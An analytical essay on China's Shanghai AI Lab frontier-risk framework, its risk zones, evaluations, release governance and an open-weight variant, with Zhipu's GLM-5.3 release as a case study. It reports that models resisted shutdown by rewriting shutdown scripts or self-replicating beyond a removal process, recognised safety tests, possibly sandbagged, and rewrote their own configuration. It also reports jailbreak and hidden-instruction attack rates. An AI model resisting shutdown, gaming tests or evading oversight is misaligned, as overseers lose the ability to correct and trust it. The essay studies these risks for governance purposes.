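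Evaluators can also no longer use a public test to tell a dangerous model from a very dangerous one once the best models score near 100. Over one year, the top score on Concordia AI's platform rose from 68.9 to 88.0 on WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test of cyberattack knowledge, and from 55.4 to 91.7 on a test of exploiting software flaws.

Even an unspoiled benchmark measures a model's potential for harm only indirectly. Someone attacking a power company needs to choose a target, stay hidden and know what to do once inside. A high score doesn't show that a model can help with all of this. The attacker may also be stuck on only one step, which a low-scoring model might be able to help with.

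#### Testing through an interface

Shanghai AI Lab could test the proprietary models only through their developers' public interfaces, and it tested the DeepSeek models and the largest Llama that way too. If a model refuses to explain a dangerous procedure in such a test, the tester doesn't know whether the model lacks the knowledge or has been trained to withhold it. The difference matters if someone later finds a jailbreak, because a model that has the knowledge could then reveal it.

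The developer can settle the question by testing a version of the model without safety training. Outsiders can do something similar with open-weight models by modifying them. The Lab could not do this with GPT or Claude, so its comparison of Chinese and Western models isn't entirely fair. A closed model's low score may reflect a filter that would not be there if its weights leaked.

Outsiders can also usually begin testing only once a model is on the market, so their tests through a public interface can't catch risks that emerge during development. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, especially because risks now emerge at this earlier stage.

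Inside access doesn't guarantee good tests either. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report* (2025) judged the companies' risk evaluations narrow in scope and weak in validity, and the external reviews "far from independent".

#### Models that recognise a test

Fattahi's (2026) summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as one critical finding that models are learning to tell safety tests from real use. This ability undermines some tests more than others.

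The instructions for the capture-the-flag test tell the model that it is playing a game. This has little effect on the results as long as the model tries its best, because the Lab is measuring what it can do. Recognizing a test is a bigger problem in tests of deception and self-replication, which are meant to show what a model would do in a situation it treats as real. A model that detects a test may behave well only because of that.

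Deliberate underperformance is the hardest case to test for. A model that is good at hiding its abilities may also be good at recognising a test for this, so the most skilful models could perform normally during the test and get a green result.

For deception and self-replication, a yellow result is more informative than a green one. In July 2025, the Lab placed some reasoning models in the yellow zone based on behavior it had observed. The green results for the rest may mean that these models are honest, that they are not yet capable enough, or that they recognized they were being tested. The last explanation becomes more likely as models improve, so green results in these areas become less informative.

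### What has replaced the 2025 scores

The July 2025 zones are now out of date. The Lab's second report cites an estimate by METR that the length of task an AI agent can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown about fivefold between July 2025 and December 2026.

The green-zone result for cyber offence went out of date fastest. Within months, Concordia AI recorded a top score of 40% on CyBench, where the Lab's best model had reached 25%. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* dates the first successes on expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience, to 2025 as well. Fattahi reports that AI agents have reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. These results don't contradict the Lab's finding that "no model crossed the yellow line", but that finding covers 18 models that almost nobody would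 now call frontier.

The Lab's suspicion in 2025 that models had reached the yellow zone in biology has held up better. AISI found that models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open questions, writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting in the laboratory. Troubleshooting is close to the Lab's test, which asked models to find errors in procedures.

Newer public results often measure safeguards, and some testers now keep their questions secret. The AI security company Gray Swan runs the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which has reports on 78 models and keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. For 54 models, it estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets the model to help with chemical weapons. In November 2026, the figure was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon.

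Those rates are low, but they are for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 13% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 44% against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures and a developer can block an account after the third suspicious request. Still, a percentage can serve as a threshold only if the tester states how many attempts an attacker gets.

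Both of Shanghai AI Lab's reports predate version 2.0 of the framework. A developer placing a model in a zone under the new version can use the Lab's methods but will have to choose its own cutoffs.

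## Deciding on release, safeguards and oversight

A model's zone determines whether and how its developer may release it. Shanghai AI Lab gave a rule for each zone in its July 2025 test report. Tse and colleagues word the rules slightly differently in the open-weight framework, which follows version 2.0.

| Zone | Rule in the 2025 test report | General rule in the open-weight framework |
|---|---|---|
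| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Deploy with standard measures |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Enhanced safeguards and authorisation |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until safeguards have reduced the risk enough | Extraordinary measures, such as restrictions on development and deployment |

The newer wording also requires someone to authorise a release in the yellow zone. It may be weaker for the red zone, because a developer can "restrict" development and still continue training under tighter rules, whereas suspending development would require it to stop.

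The older rule also has a gap, because a developer can comply by suspending only deployment. That would keep the public from using a model that can help design a pathogen. It would do much less about a model that resists being shut down, because the developer's own staff may already be using it to write code and run experiments. To address loss of control, a halt also has to cover development and internal use.

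Green models need the least attention, but monitoring them is hard once they work as agents. In its second report, Shanghai AI Lab found that OpenClaw agents stored what they learned from other agents in six forms, including log files, new notes and changes to their own code. Monitoring only one of these can miss a change. Agents running on more advanced models, especially MiniMax-M2.1, also rewrote their "SOUL" file, which is part of their configuration. Agents on weaker models read the same posts but did not change the file.

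In this case the changes seem to have been harmless. The Lab gave four models the file that a MiniMax agent had rewritten, and hidden instructions in web pages then fooled them 3 to 20 percentage points less often. The Lab attributes this to the unusually large share of forum posts that discussed security. On a forum with worse advice, an agent could drift out of the green zone after release without its developer changing anything.

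### Safeguards in the yellow zone

According to Tse and colleagues, Version 2.0 has three main safeguards for yellow models: identity checks on users, limits on the model's inputs and outputs, and oversight of where and how people deploy it.

Identity checks, which banks call "know your customer" rules, let a developer give a virologist at a known institute answers that it withholds from everyone else. The checks fail if someone steals or resells an account. A filter on inputs and outputs can block any question that looks dangerous before it reaches the model, and any such answer before it reaches the user. An attacker may get past the filter by splitting a dangerous task into harmless-looking questions. Oversight of deployment can restrict where a model is used. For example, a developer might allow it in a power company's offices but not in its control room.

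Overseeing the setting in which an agent runs is probably the most useful of the three against loss of control. In the second report's self-replication test, the Lab told an agent to keep its service running while an automated process kept removing copies of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning, set up a separate copy beyond the reach of that process in 70% of runs, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 50%. Most of the models tested never did so. A developer could prevent this by denying the agent permission to start new services, regardless of the model's tendencies. Telling the agent not to copy itself is less reliable, because the Lab found that the threat of shutdown could bring the behaviour back despite a prohibition.

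Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) reports how much safeguards around a model help. Jailbreak attacks that adapted to the model's responses cut its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk. Guardrails raised its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. They therefore offset much of the drop, but less than half of it in at least one area.

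In the same assessment, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Concordia AI warns that the model often recognised this kind of test, so neither figure is firm. Should a developer choose the zone using the result with guardrails or the one without?

Tse and colleagues leave unclear whether a model's risk zone should reflect its safeguards. They put a model in the green zone if its residual risk is broadly acceptable, which suggests counting the safeguards. But they also say that the zone determines which safeguards the model needs, which suggests classifying it without them. If a filter moves a model from yellow to green, a manager could argue that the model no longer needs the filter. A developer could avoid this by recording one zone for the model without safeguards and another for the product, and by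 keeping the filter for as long as the first zone is yellow.

All of these safeguards depend on the developer keeping control of the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without an identity check or a filter, so a closed model in the yellow zone also needs protection against theft. Tse and colleagues don't mention weight security in their account of version 2.0, but this is only weak evidence that the framework omits it, because they are explaining what changes when a developer publishes the weights, which makes theft irrelevant.

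### Who decides

Under Version 2.0, a developer should set up risk committees, review boards and internal lines of accountability. Tse and colleagues don't specify which of these makes the final decision when a product team wants to launch and a reviewer objects.

The EU Code of Practice is more precise, requiring companies to assign four responsibilities. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report by DG CNECT, the European Commission's technology department, lists them as risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They are divided so that nobody assesses their own work. For example, the head of a model team might own the risk, a risk officer might support and monitor that team, an auditor might check the work of both, and a board committee might oversee all of them.

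Companies must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Testers who have to borrow processors from the product team, for example, will run fewer tests in the weeks before a launch.

Western company frameworks don't always meet this standard. Microsoft leaves the final decision to its executive officers or their delegates, who also judge whether staff made their recommendation in good faith. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no mention of a management risk committee in Microsoft's framework and gave it 0% on that point. The Shanghai framework recommends such a committee, so it would do better, at least on paper. But outsiders can tell from Microsoft's rule who is to blame for a bad release, which they can't tell from the Shanghai recommendation.

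### What makes a developer stop

The idea of pausing predates most of these documents. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described good practice as setting thresholds in advance, committing to specific safeguards at each one, and being prepared to pause development or deployment if those safeguards are not in place.

Under most Western frameworks, developers still halt when a model has a dangerous ability without adequate safeguards. Microsoft promises that "we will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Under the Shanghai framework, developers halt when a model crosses a red line, and they may similarly resume once they have reduced the risk. The practical difference is that the evidence for a red line must include a judgment about probability as well as a test.

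Two major Western developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have weakened their promises to pause. On April 15, 2025, OpenAI introduced the clause that lets it adjust its requirements after a rival's release. Anthropic went further in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Earlier versions had committed the company to pausing if its safeguards fell behind its models. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause even if other companies did not, and separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it recommended to the whole industry. Those recommendations, like the Shanghai framework, are voluntary.

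Both changes rest on a serious argument, that one company holding back may not make the world much safer. But a promise to pause matters only when it is hard to keep, and competition makes it hard, so a company that will stop only if its competitors do has promised very little.

Some changes have gone the other way. OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework covers events that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. This threshold is far lower than the one in the company's Preparedness Framework. The newer document also includes an incident response plan. Since January 2026, California's law has made it harder for a company to ignore a pause it wrote into its own framework.

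Shanghai AI Lab's red-zone rule, as worded, has no exception for competition, which makes it stricter than OpenAI's. It is easier to be this strict in a template.

### Outside checks and later changes

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* found that only some company frameworks include outside assessment, and only some include incident reporting. METR's sample framework treats outside assessment as optional.

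The best Chinese example so far is Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813. DeepSeek commissioned the work, but Concordia AI designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. DeepSeek had no right to review or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These are good terms, and the unflattering results are some evidence that they worked.

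But the assessment was not a condition of release. Concordia AI published it on November 26, 2026, more than three months after August 13, apparently the date in the model's name. An outside check can influence a release only if it happens beforehand and someone has agreed to act on it. Concordia AI also tested the model only through its interface. Tse and colleagues recommend giving auditors full access before release, at least for open-weight models.

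The rules for changing a document also differ. California's law requires large developers to explain material changes publicly. Changes to the Shanghai framework simply appear in a new version. AI45Lab keeps a public version history, but readers still have to compare the texts to see that the number of areas with red lines apparently fell from seven to five.

Revisions to the Shanghai framework could matter a good deal to a company that adopted it as a template. If Zhipu promised to follow "the Shanghai framework" without naming a version, a looser version 3.0 could weaken that promise without Zhipu having to announce anything. An adopter should name the version it follows and explain any later switch.

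### METR's checklist

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, is a convenient checklist because METR drew it from the twelve published company policies. The Shanghai framework covers most of its elements at least in part.

| Element | In the Shanghai framework? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Partly | Yellow lines mark dangerous abilities, but developers have to choose the cutoffs |
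| Security of model weights | Not shown | Tse and colleagues don't mention it in their account of version 2.0 |
| Safeguards in deployment | Yes | Identity checks, limits on inputs and outputs, oversight of use |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | A model in the red zone calls for suspension |
| Conditions for halting development | Partly | The 2025 rule lets a developer suspend deployment alone |
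| Bringing out a model's full abilities in tests | Partly | Developers should look at what a model can do without added safeguards, but the Lab's own hacking test gave each model one run of 30 messages |
| Timing of tests | Yes | Before training, before release and after release |
| Accountability | Partly | Committees and review boards, but the roles stay empty until a developer adopts the text |
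| Updating the policy | Partly | The authors number their versions, but an adopter could edit its own copy |

This is a respectable result, since some of the twelve company policies lack capability thresholds or conditions for halting development.

The checklist is a poor guide to how much protection a document gives. METR designed it to describe policies that companies had already adopted, but a template can include every element without changing how anyone releases a model.

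### Whom the framework binds

The main objection to the Shanghai framework is that it only makes recommendations. Its usual verbs, "should" and "recommend", support this objection, but some of the zone rules sound firmer. Shanghai AI Lab writes that red-zone models "necessitate" suspension, and Tse and colleagues write that release "is suspended or postponed" when a model crosses a red line. Neither sentence specifies who must carry out the suspension. AI45Lab's project page describes helping "teams" to assess and prioritise risks consistently and offers recommendations for periodic re-evaluation, but it contains no promise about the Lab's own releases.

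The Lab builds its own models, so it could answer much of the objection by applying the framework to them. It has not done so in either test report. The 18 models in the July 2025 report and the 13 listed in the February 2026 report all came from other developers.

Timing only partly explains this. The Lab released Intern-S1, an open-weight model for scientific work that includes chemistry and the life sciences, in late July 2025. That was too late for the first report, which covered models available by July 10, but not for the second, which covered models available by January 31, 2026. A scientific model would have been particularly useful for assessing the biological and chemical risks that the Lab had left unsettled, but the second report did not assess those risks for any model.

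The Lab may have assessed its models privately or in a separate publication. It may also have thought that an evaluator should not grade its own products alongside those of its competitors. That would be a fair reason to leave them out of a comparison, but not to withhold how it decides on its own releases. The Lab could publish a page for each new model with the zone, the evidence and the name of the person who approved the release. Without such disclosures, there is little public evidence that the framework has ever delayed or changed a release, even at the Lab, which wrote it.

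### What a template can change

Supporters of the framework can reply that it was never meant to bind one company. As a shared template, it can give regulators a draft to work from and companies a common vocabulary. Both benefits are plausible, and there is some evidence for each.

The evidence on standards is mostly about who works on them. Zhou Bowen, the Lab's director, chairs a TC260 working group on AI safety standards, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. His vice-chairs include Wei Kai of CAICT and an official from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. At the group's first meeting, on March 31, 2026, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for ways for countries to recognise each other's evaluation results.

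The man who proposed the yellow and red lines is therefore in a good position to put them into a national standard, but he has not yet done so. TC260's priorities for 2026 include the security classification of AI applications, which is different from deciding whether to release a frontier model. A TC260 standard with instructions for developers to suspend release at a red line would be much stronger evidence.

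The DeepSeek assessment is the most interesting example of company practice. It covers cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, which are almost exactly the areas with red lines in version 2.0 of the framework. DeepSeek, a large Chinese developer, paid for these tests and allowed bad results to be published.

It is less clear that the framework was the reason. Concordia AI's summary doesn't mention the framework or place the model in a zone. Concordia AI also helped write the framework, so it would probably have used a similar list whatever DeepSeek asked for. The title uses "systemic risk" in the EU Code's sense, not the Shanghai framework's, so DeepSeek may have been thinking about customers and regulators in Europe.

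Other signs of influence are weaker. A Tsinghua University web page says that international AI safety institutions have adopted Shanghai AI Lab's first test report, but it doesn't name any. Adoption would show that other evaluators find the Lab's tests useful, but not that developers follow its rules on release.

AI Frontiers reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Adopting the new template would have been an easy way to start. Almost a year after it came out, Zhipu, Alibaba and DeepSeek still had not published their own frameworks, so a lack of suitable wording probably was not what had stopped them.

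## Managing models whose weights are published

The Shanghai framework's main safeguards for yellow-zone models, such as identity checks and filters, depend on the developer controlling access to the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up this control, and many of the leading Chinese models have open weights. Shen (2026) writes that China has to balance the security risks of open models against their crucial role in its technological race with the United States. In the open-weight framework of November 2026, Concordia AI and Zhipu adapt each of the six stages to such models.

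A developer can't withdraw a model once its weights are public. If it finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model, it can fix the flaw for all users at once or switch the model off. With published weights, it can only release a corrected version and hope that people adopt it, without knowing who is still running the old version or for what purpose.

Tse and colleagues nevertheless begin with the benefits of openness. Outsiders can check a developer's claims, researchers can study a model's internal workings, organisations can keep sensitive data on their own computers, and control of the technology spreads beyond a few companies and countries. Openness also helps defenders. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, said it had used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 against an OpenAI agent that had broken into its systems. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*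 (2026), it turned to GLM-5.2 after the guardrails on American frontier models had blocked its requests for help investigating the attack.

### Judging a model by its worst modification

Tse and colleagues divide the people who might use a published model into four tiers:

- Ordinary users run the model without changing it, though they may use published jailbreaks and other ready-made tools.
- Skilled developers can retrain it on a single machine with cheap methods such as LoRA, which adjusts only a small number of added parameters.
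- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build agents around it.
- Well-resourced actors have expertise, data, money and computing power comparable to the developer's own.

A developer that keeps its weights private can choose which of these groups to admit, but an open release reaches all four at once. If a professional team removes a model's safeguards and uploads the modified version, ordinary users can download it without knowing how to remove the safeguards themselves. The safeguards therefore last only until one capable person removes them and shares the result.

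The size of the largest open models offers some protection against misuse. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and retraining them takes a lot of computing power. But computing power can be rented, and a criminal who can't run a modified model could pay someone else to run it.

For these reasons, Tse and colleagues want developers to judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced actor could get it to do. A developer might test this by training a copy of its model to stop refusing requests, training that copy further on tasks from a dangerous field, and comparing its abilities with those of other open and closed models. OpenAI researchers did this in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adapting the company's own open model for biological and cyber misuse to estimate the added risk.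 Tse and colleagues consider such worst-case tests necessary before an open release, and the full access they want for auditors would let outsiders run them too.

The safety gap is the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. It tends to widen as models get larger, so developers should estimate it before deciding how large a model to train. If they wait until a finished model fails a worst-case test, they will already have paid for the training and will have a strong reason to release the model.

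Even a thorough worst-case test gives only an estimate. The developer can try the attacks it knows about, but the weights will still be available when someone invents a better one. An open developer can't counter a new attack by changing a filter, as a closed developer can, so it has to leave a margin for attacks that don't exist yet.

### Lower thresholds and societal resilience

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody filters its answers. Suppose a closed developer's filter stops nine out of ten malicious requests. If harm were proportional to the help that attackers receive, an unfiltered open model would cause the same expected harm with a tenth as much help per request.

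The framework doesn't specify how much lower the threshold should be, and it contains no numerical threshold for any risk. Zhipu would be following the recommendation whether it lowered its threshold for cyber offence by 5% or 90%. Tse and colleagues add that thresholds for models with published weights might rise over time if the community gets better at finding threats. Without a starting figure, outsiders would have trouble noticing such a change.

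The open-weight framework also adds a fourth dimension to E-T-C analysis: societal resilience, or a society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm caused by AI. Examples include good computer security, public education about misinformation, and checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA. A release crosses the threshold when the environment, threat source and capability together create more risk than this resilience can absorb.

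This is a useful addition because the same model can be more or less dangerous at different times. A model that finds flaws in a widely used program is much less dangerous once the program's users have installed a fix. A developer could therefore give defenders access to its model first and publish the weights later. Open release can also add to resilience, since defenders can adapt the model to their own systems. According to Tse and colleagues, the net effect depends on whether defences improve faster than the models do and faster than attackers obtain those models.

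But resilience is hard to measure, and a company that wants to release a model can easily overestimate how resilient society is. Tse and colleagues refer to the resilience of "the receiving society", but a published model reaches every society. A bank in Shanghai may install a security update the day it comes out, while a rural hospital elsewhere still runs software its supplier stopped updating years ago. The developer would have to set a threshold that protects the hospital too, or explain why it doesn't.

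### Comparing a release with what is already available

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A new open model adds little if it only offers capabilities that are already cheap and easy to get. Tse and colleagues recommend measuring marginal risk against existing tools and proprietary models, and note that most current evaluations don't do so systematically.

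They scale a developer's work to how its model compares with the best closed ones:

- A model that exceeds the closed frontier needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring after release.
- A model that matches the closed frontier needs standardised tests and shared safety guidance.
- A model well below it needs only simpler tests and self-governance by the community and industry.

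Open models rarely reach the top group on the framework's scale, so most would avoid its strictest treatment. In July 2026, AISI estimated that GLM-5.2, then the most capable open model in cyber offence, trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months. The gap is narrowing; it was six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The best closed model is a poor baseline for assessing an open model's misuse risk, because criminals may not be able to use it. Anthropic makes Mythos, its model for advanced cybersecurity work, available only to vetted organisations. An open model slightly worse than Mythos would rank at or below the frontier, but it could still be far better than anything criminals had before. The developer should compare its model with existing open models and with what criminals can get closed models to do despite their safeguards.

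Another problem is that as closed models improve, the same open model drops from the second group to the third, so its developer can do less testing even though the model is as capable as before. This makes some sense if defenders have adapted and equivalent tools are already widely available. Otherwise, the developer would be relaxing its tests only because other companies had built more dangerous models.

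### The revised zones

Tse and colleagues keep the green, yellow and red zones but change what a developer may do in each.

| Zone | Rule for an open-weight model | Condition or consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Full release of the weights | Risk is broadly acceptable for the original model and for likely modifications, including versions that someone has retrained for harm |
| Yellow | Restricted or staged release | Developers and hosting platforms apply safeguards; options include access for vetted researchers, or access through the developer's own service while it decides about the weights |
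| Red | Suspend or postpone release | The developer evaluates the model again; if a published model turns out to be red, others have to help limit the damage |

The green rule is demanding because a developer can't rely on the model's safe behavior in a chat window, which the people most likely to do harm will remove. Tse and colleagues also want developers to report wider uncertainty about the remaining risk of an open model than of a closed one, because safety training is the only safeguard that still applies after an open model's release and nobody can be sure how long it will last.

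The yellow rule has a loophole. "Staged release" can mean that a developer gives a model to security researchers, then to paying customers, and finally to everyone. At the last stage, the developer publishes the weights in full, which the table otherwise allows only for green models. A developer could reach this stage simply by waiting, without ever showing that modified versions of the model were acceptably safe. Allowing the final stage only after the developer has reclassified the model as green, using evidence from the earlier stages, would close the loophole.

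### Safeguards that survive release

Tse and colleagues describe filtering training data as one of the most durable safeguards. If a model never learned how to culture a dangerous pathogen, a user can't simply reactivate that knowledge. In the studies they cite, models trained on filtered data resisted malicious retraining much better than models with safeguards added afterwards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

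Even if a developer filters documents out of the training data, an attacker can give them to the model while it works, a risk TC260 raised in its discussion of weapons knowledge. Researchers also don't know precisely which texts produce which abilities. Filtering seems best suited to specialised knowledge, such as laboratory procedures for a few pathogens. It suits hacking less well, because much of what a model needs to attack software is ordinary programming knowledge, which a developer can't remove without ruining a coding model.

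Safeguards that developers add later are much weaker. "Unlearning" is meant to make a trained model forget dangerous knowledge, but Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide the knowledge instead, and that researchers have defeated leading methods by retraining the model on as few as ten unrelated examples. Ordinary refusal training is about as fragile. Retraining on a small number of harmful examples can undo it, and an attacker can get the model itself to write them.

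Some newer methods are meant to embed safeguards so deeply that removing them would take almost as much work as training a new model. Another approach is to store a dangerous ability in a separate module during training and leave that module out of the release. The developer could then keep the complete model for verified users, but so far researchers have demonstrated this approach only at small scale. Developers can also publish a guard model that screens requests and answers. Anyone can switch it off, but it still helps honest users who want to prevent accidents.

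After release, the platforms that distribute models hold much of the remaining control. They can check the identity of people who download a model and remove versions modified for crime. But restrictions on use often disappear when people upload modified copies, and a file that one platform removes can reappear on another. Tse and colleagues leave open who is responsible when someone modifies a released model and does harm with it.

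### How Zhipu released GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but delayed publishing its weights for about two weeks. Zhipu said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company wanted to finish its security assessments and strengthen the safeguards first. Baptista and Chen of Reuters quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. The precedent matters even though Wagner is not a detached observer, having later given feedback on the open-weight framework.

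Zhipu's published figures help explain the caution. CyberGym tests whether a model can find known flaws, ExploitBench tests whether it can turn flaws into working attacks, and ExploitGym measures how many attack-development tasks it completes in a fixed time.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
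| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 tasks | 105 tasks | 181 tasks |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. It scored more than twice as high on ExploitBench as GLM-5.2, which anyone could already download, and completed more than three times as many timed tasks. Its marginal risk therefore looks modest if the baseline is closed frontier models, but large if the baseline is the tools attackers already had.

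Zhipu used the same base model for both versions, so it could not have filtered the original training data more strictly after GLM-5.2 without training a new base model. The improvement came from later training, in which the model practised longer and more varied tasks. Axios reports that these included cyber tasks that Zhipu chose specifically to make the model better at finding vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the company's model card describes the resulting abilities as emergent and faster to develop than expected, with the largest gains in the later steps of an attack. Both accounts can be true, because a company may train a model to find flaws and still be surprised by how well it exploits them. In that case, the choice of practice tasks is an important safeguard, but the open-weight framework's advice on mitigation before training covers only data filtering.

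Selected security partners received the model first, in controlled settings. Zhipu then planned to widen access, with the most sensitive cyber functions reserved for verified users. It also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. On August 28, exactly two weeks after the announcement, the weights appeared on Hugging Face. Cornelißen puts the minimum hardware requirement at 217 gigabytes, which excludes most home computers but not a professional team. (The model's page, *GLM-5.3*, lists a licence of its own, not the MIT licence reported in *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.)

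Most of these protections work only on Zhipu's own service. The company can screen requests that pass through its servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can run them without that screening. Only the refusal training comes with the weights. Zhipu acknowledged in its announcement that it could not control how people modified or used the model.

Two weeks is enough time for useful tests and some urgent repairs, but it isn't long for defenders to fix what the model can find. Zhipu said its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, and the maintainers of the affected software still have to write, test and distribute each repair. Anthropic had announced a comparable closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April and restricted it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Most of the defenders'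 head start therefore came from the months when no open model could do the same work.

Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of choosing the right channel, rather than just whether to publish. They write that Zhipu published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They don't say which zone GLM-5.3 was in or what result would have led to a longer delay. If the model was green, Zhipu must have judged that even a version retrained for hacking was broadly acceptable, which would be surprising because it had just held the model back over its hacking ability. If the model was yellow, the release is an example of the loophole.

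### Anthropic's warning and the case for release

A month after GLM-5.3's weights appeared, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's analysis of the model, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and that it lacked meaningful safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased the abilities available to malicious actors, though they accepted that defenders could also benefit.

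Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Zhipu, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its judgment of the model's abilities has independent support. On September 17, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. If both models had the same number of attempts, the difference could be due to chance.

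The finding on safeguards is harder to interpret. Better refusal training would have hindered ordinary users, who depend on simple tricks, but done little against a skilled developer, who can train the refusals away. Even if all of Anthropic's simple attacks had failed, the weights would still have been dangerous in the hands of the upper three tiers. Zhipu's weak safeguards added to the risk, but its decision to publish a model with these abilities added more.

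In July, five weeks before Zhipu announced the successor to GLM-5.2, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) described the older model's performance on safeguards and security as mixed.

Zhipu argued for release by saying that "an open world cannot have only open attack surfaces" and also needs "an open shield". Attackers can study open-source software freely, so its maintainers, including small teams that Anthropic would never invite into a restricted programme, should have equally good tools. Zhipu backed this up by offering to scan open-source projects for flaws. I think this is a strong argument for giving maintainers access but a weaker one for publishing the weights, since Zhipu could have offered the scans, and access for verified small teams, through its own service. Publishing the weights also gives defenders privacy and independence from Zhipu, which some of them need.

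Experience so far supports the critics less than their warnings might suggest. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in more than a month of open availability. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of reported attacks is fair evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but victims often discover a break-in late and may never learn which model the attacker used. Tse and colleagues list this loss of visibility as a separate risk of open release.

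The dispute soon extended well beyond one model. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) contrasts Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution. Both have commercial reasons for their views. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher quoted by Shen, thinks Beijing may eventually decide that models with risks like those of Mythos are too dangerous to release, especially in open form.

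### Why loss of control is missing

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. Their zone table still refers to the Shanghai framework's red lines for loss of control, so a developer should suspend the release of a model that crosses one. They do not adjust these red lines for openness, for example by setting a lower threshold.

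Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* similarly treats cyber, chemical and biological catastrophes as more likely to come from people misusing a deployed model, open or closed, while loss of control may be about as likely with any kind of deployment, including use inside the company. This makes sense if the danger comes from the model's own goals, which don't change when a company publishes the weights.

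There are still reasons to expect open and closed models to differ. A developer can't keep published weights away from an agent, which can download a copy of itself if it has internet access and then needs only the hardware to run it. People can also train an open model to resist shutdown, deliberately or by accident. And if researchers discover a hidden tendency to deceive after release, the developer can withdraw a closed model but can't recall the copies of an open one that people have downloaded.

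This suggests that a lack of evidence is a weak basis for using the same threshold for open and closed models, especially when the developer can't reverse the decision to publish the weights. It doesn't show that open models have caused more loss of control. The evidence that would persuade Tse and colleagues to add the category might come from a model whose weights have already been widely downloaded. A developer could at least repeat its self-replication tests with the agent able to download its own weights.

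### Western practice on open weights

Meta has a single framework for open and closed models. It commits the company to publishing a report on the risks of each frontier release, and to updating the report if it later opens a closed model. Meta rates a model's risk before safeguards as moderate or lower, high, or critical. A high-risk model could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophic scenario, and Meta promises to deploy it only after safeguards have reduced the risk to moderate. The safeguards also have to suit the way Meta releases the model, so a filter on its servers should not count when it considers publishing the weights. This leads to much the same result as the Chinese rule for green models.

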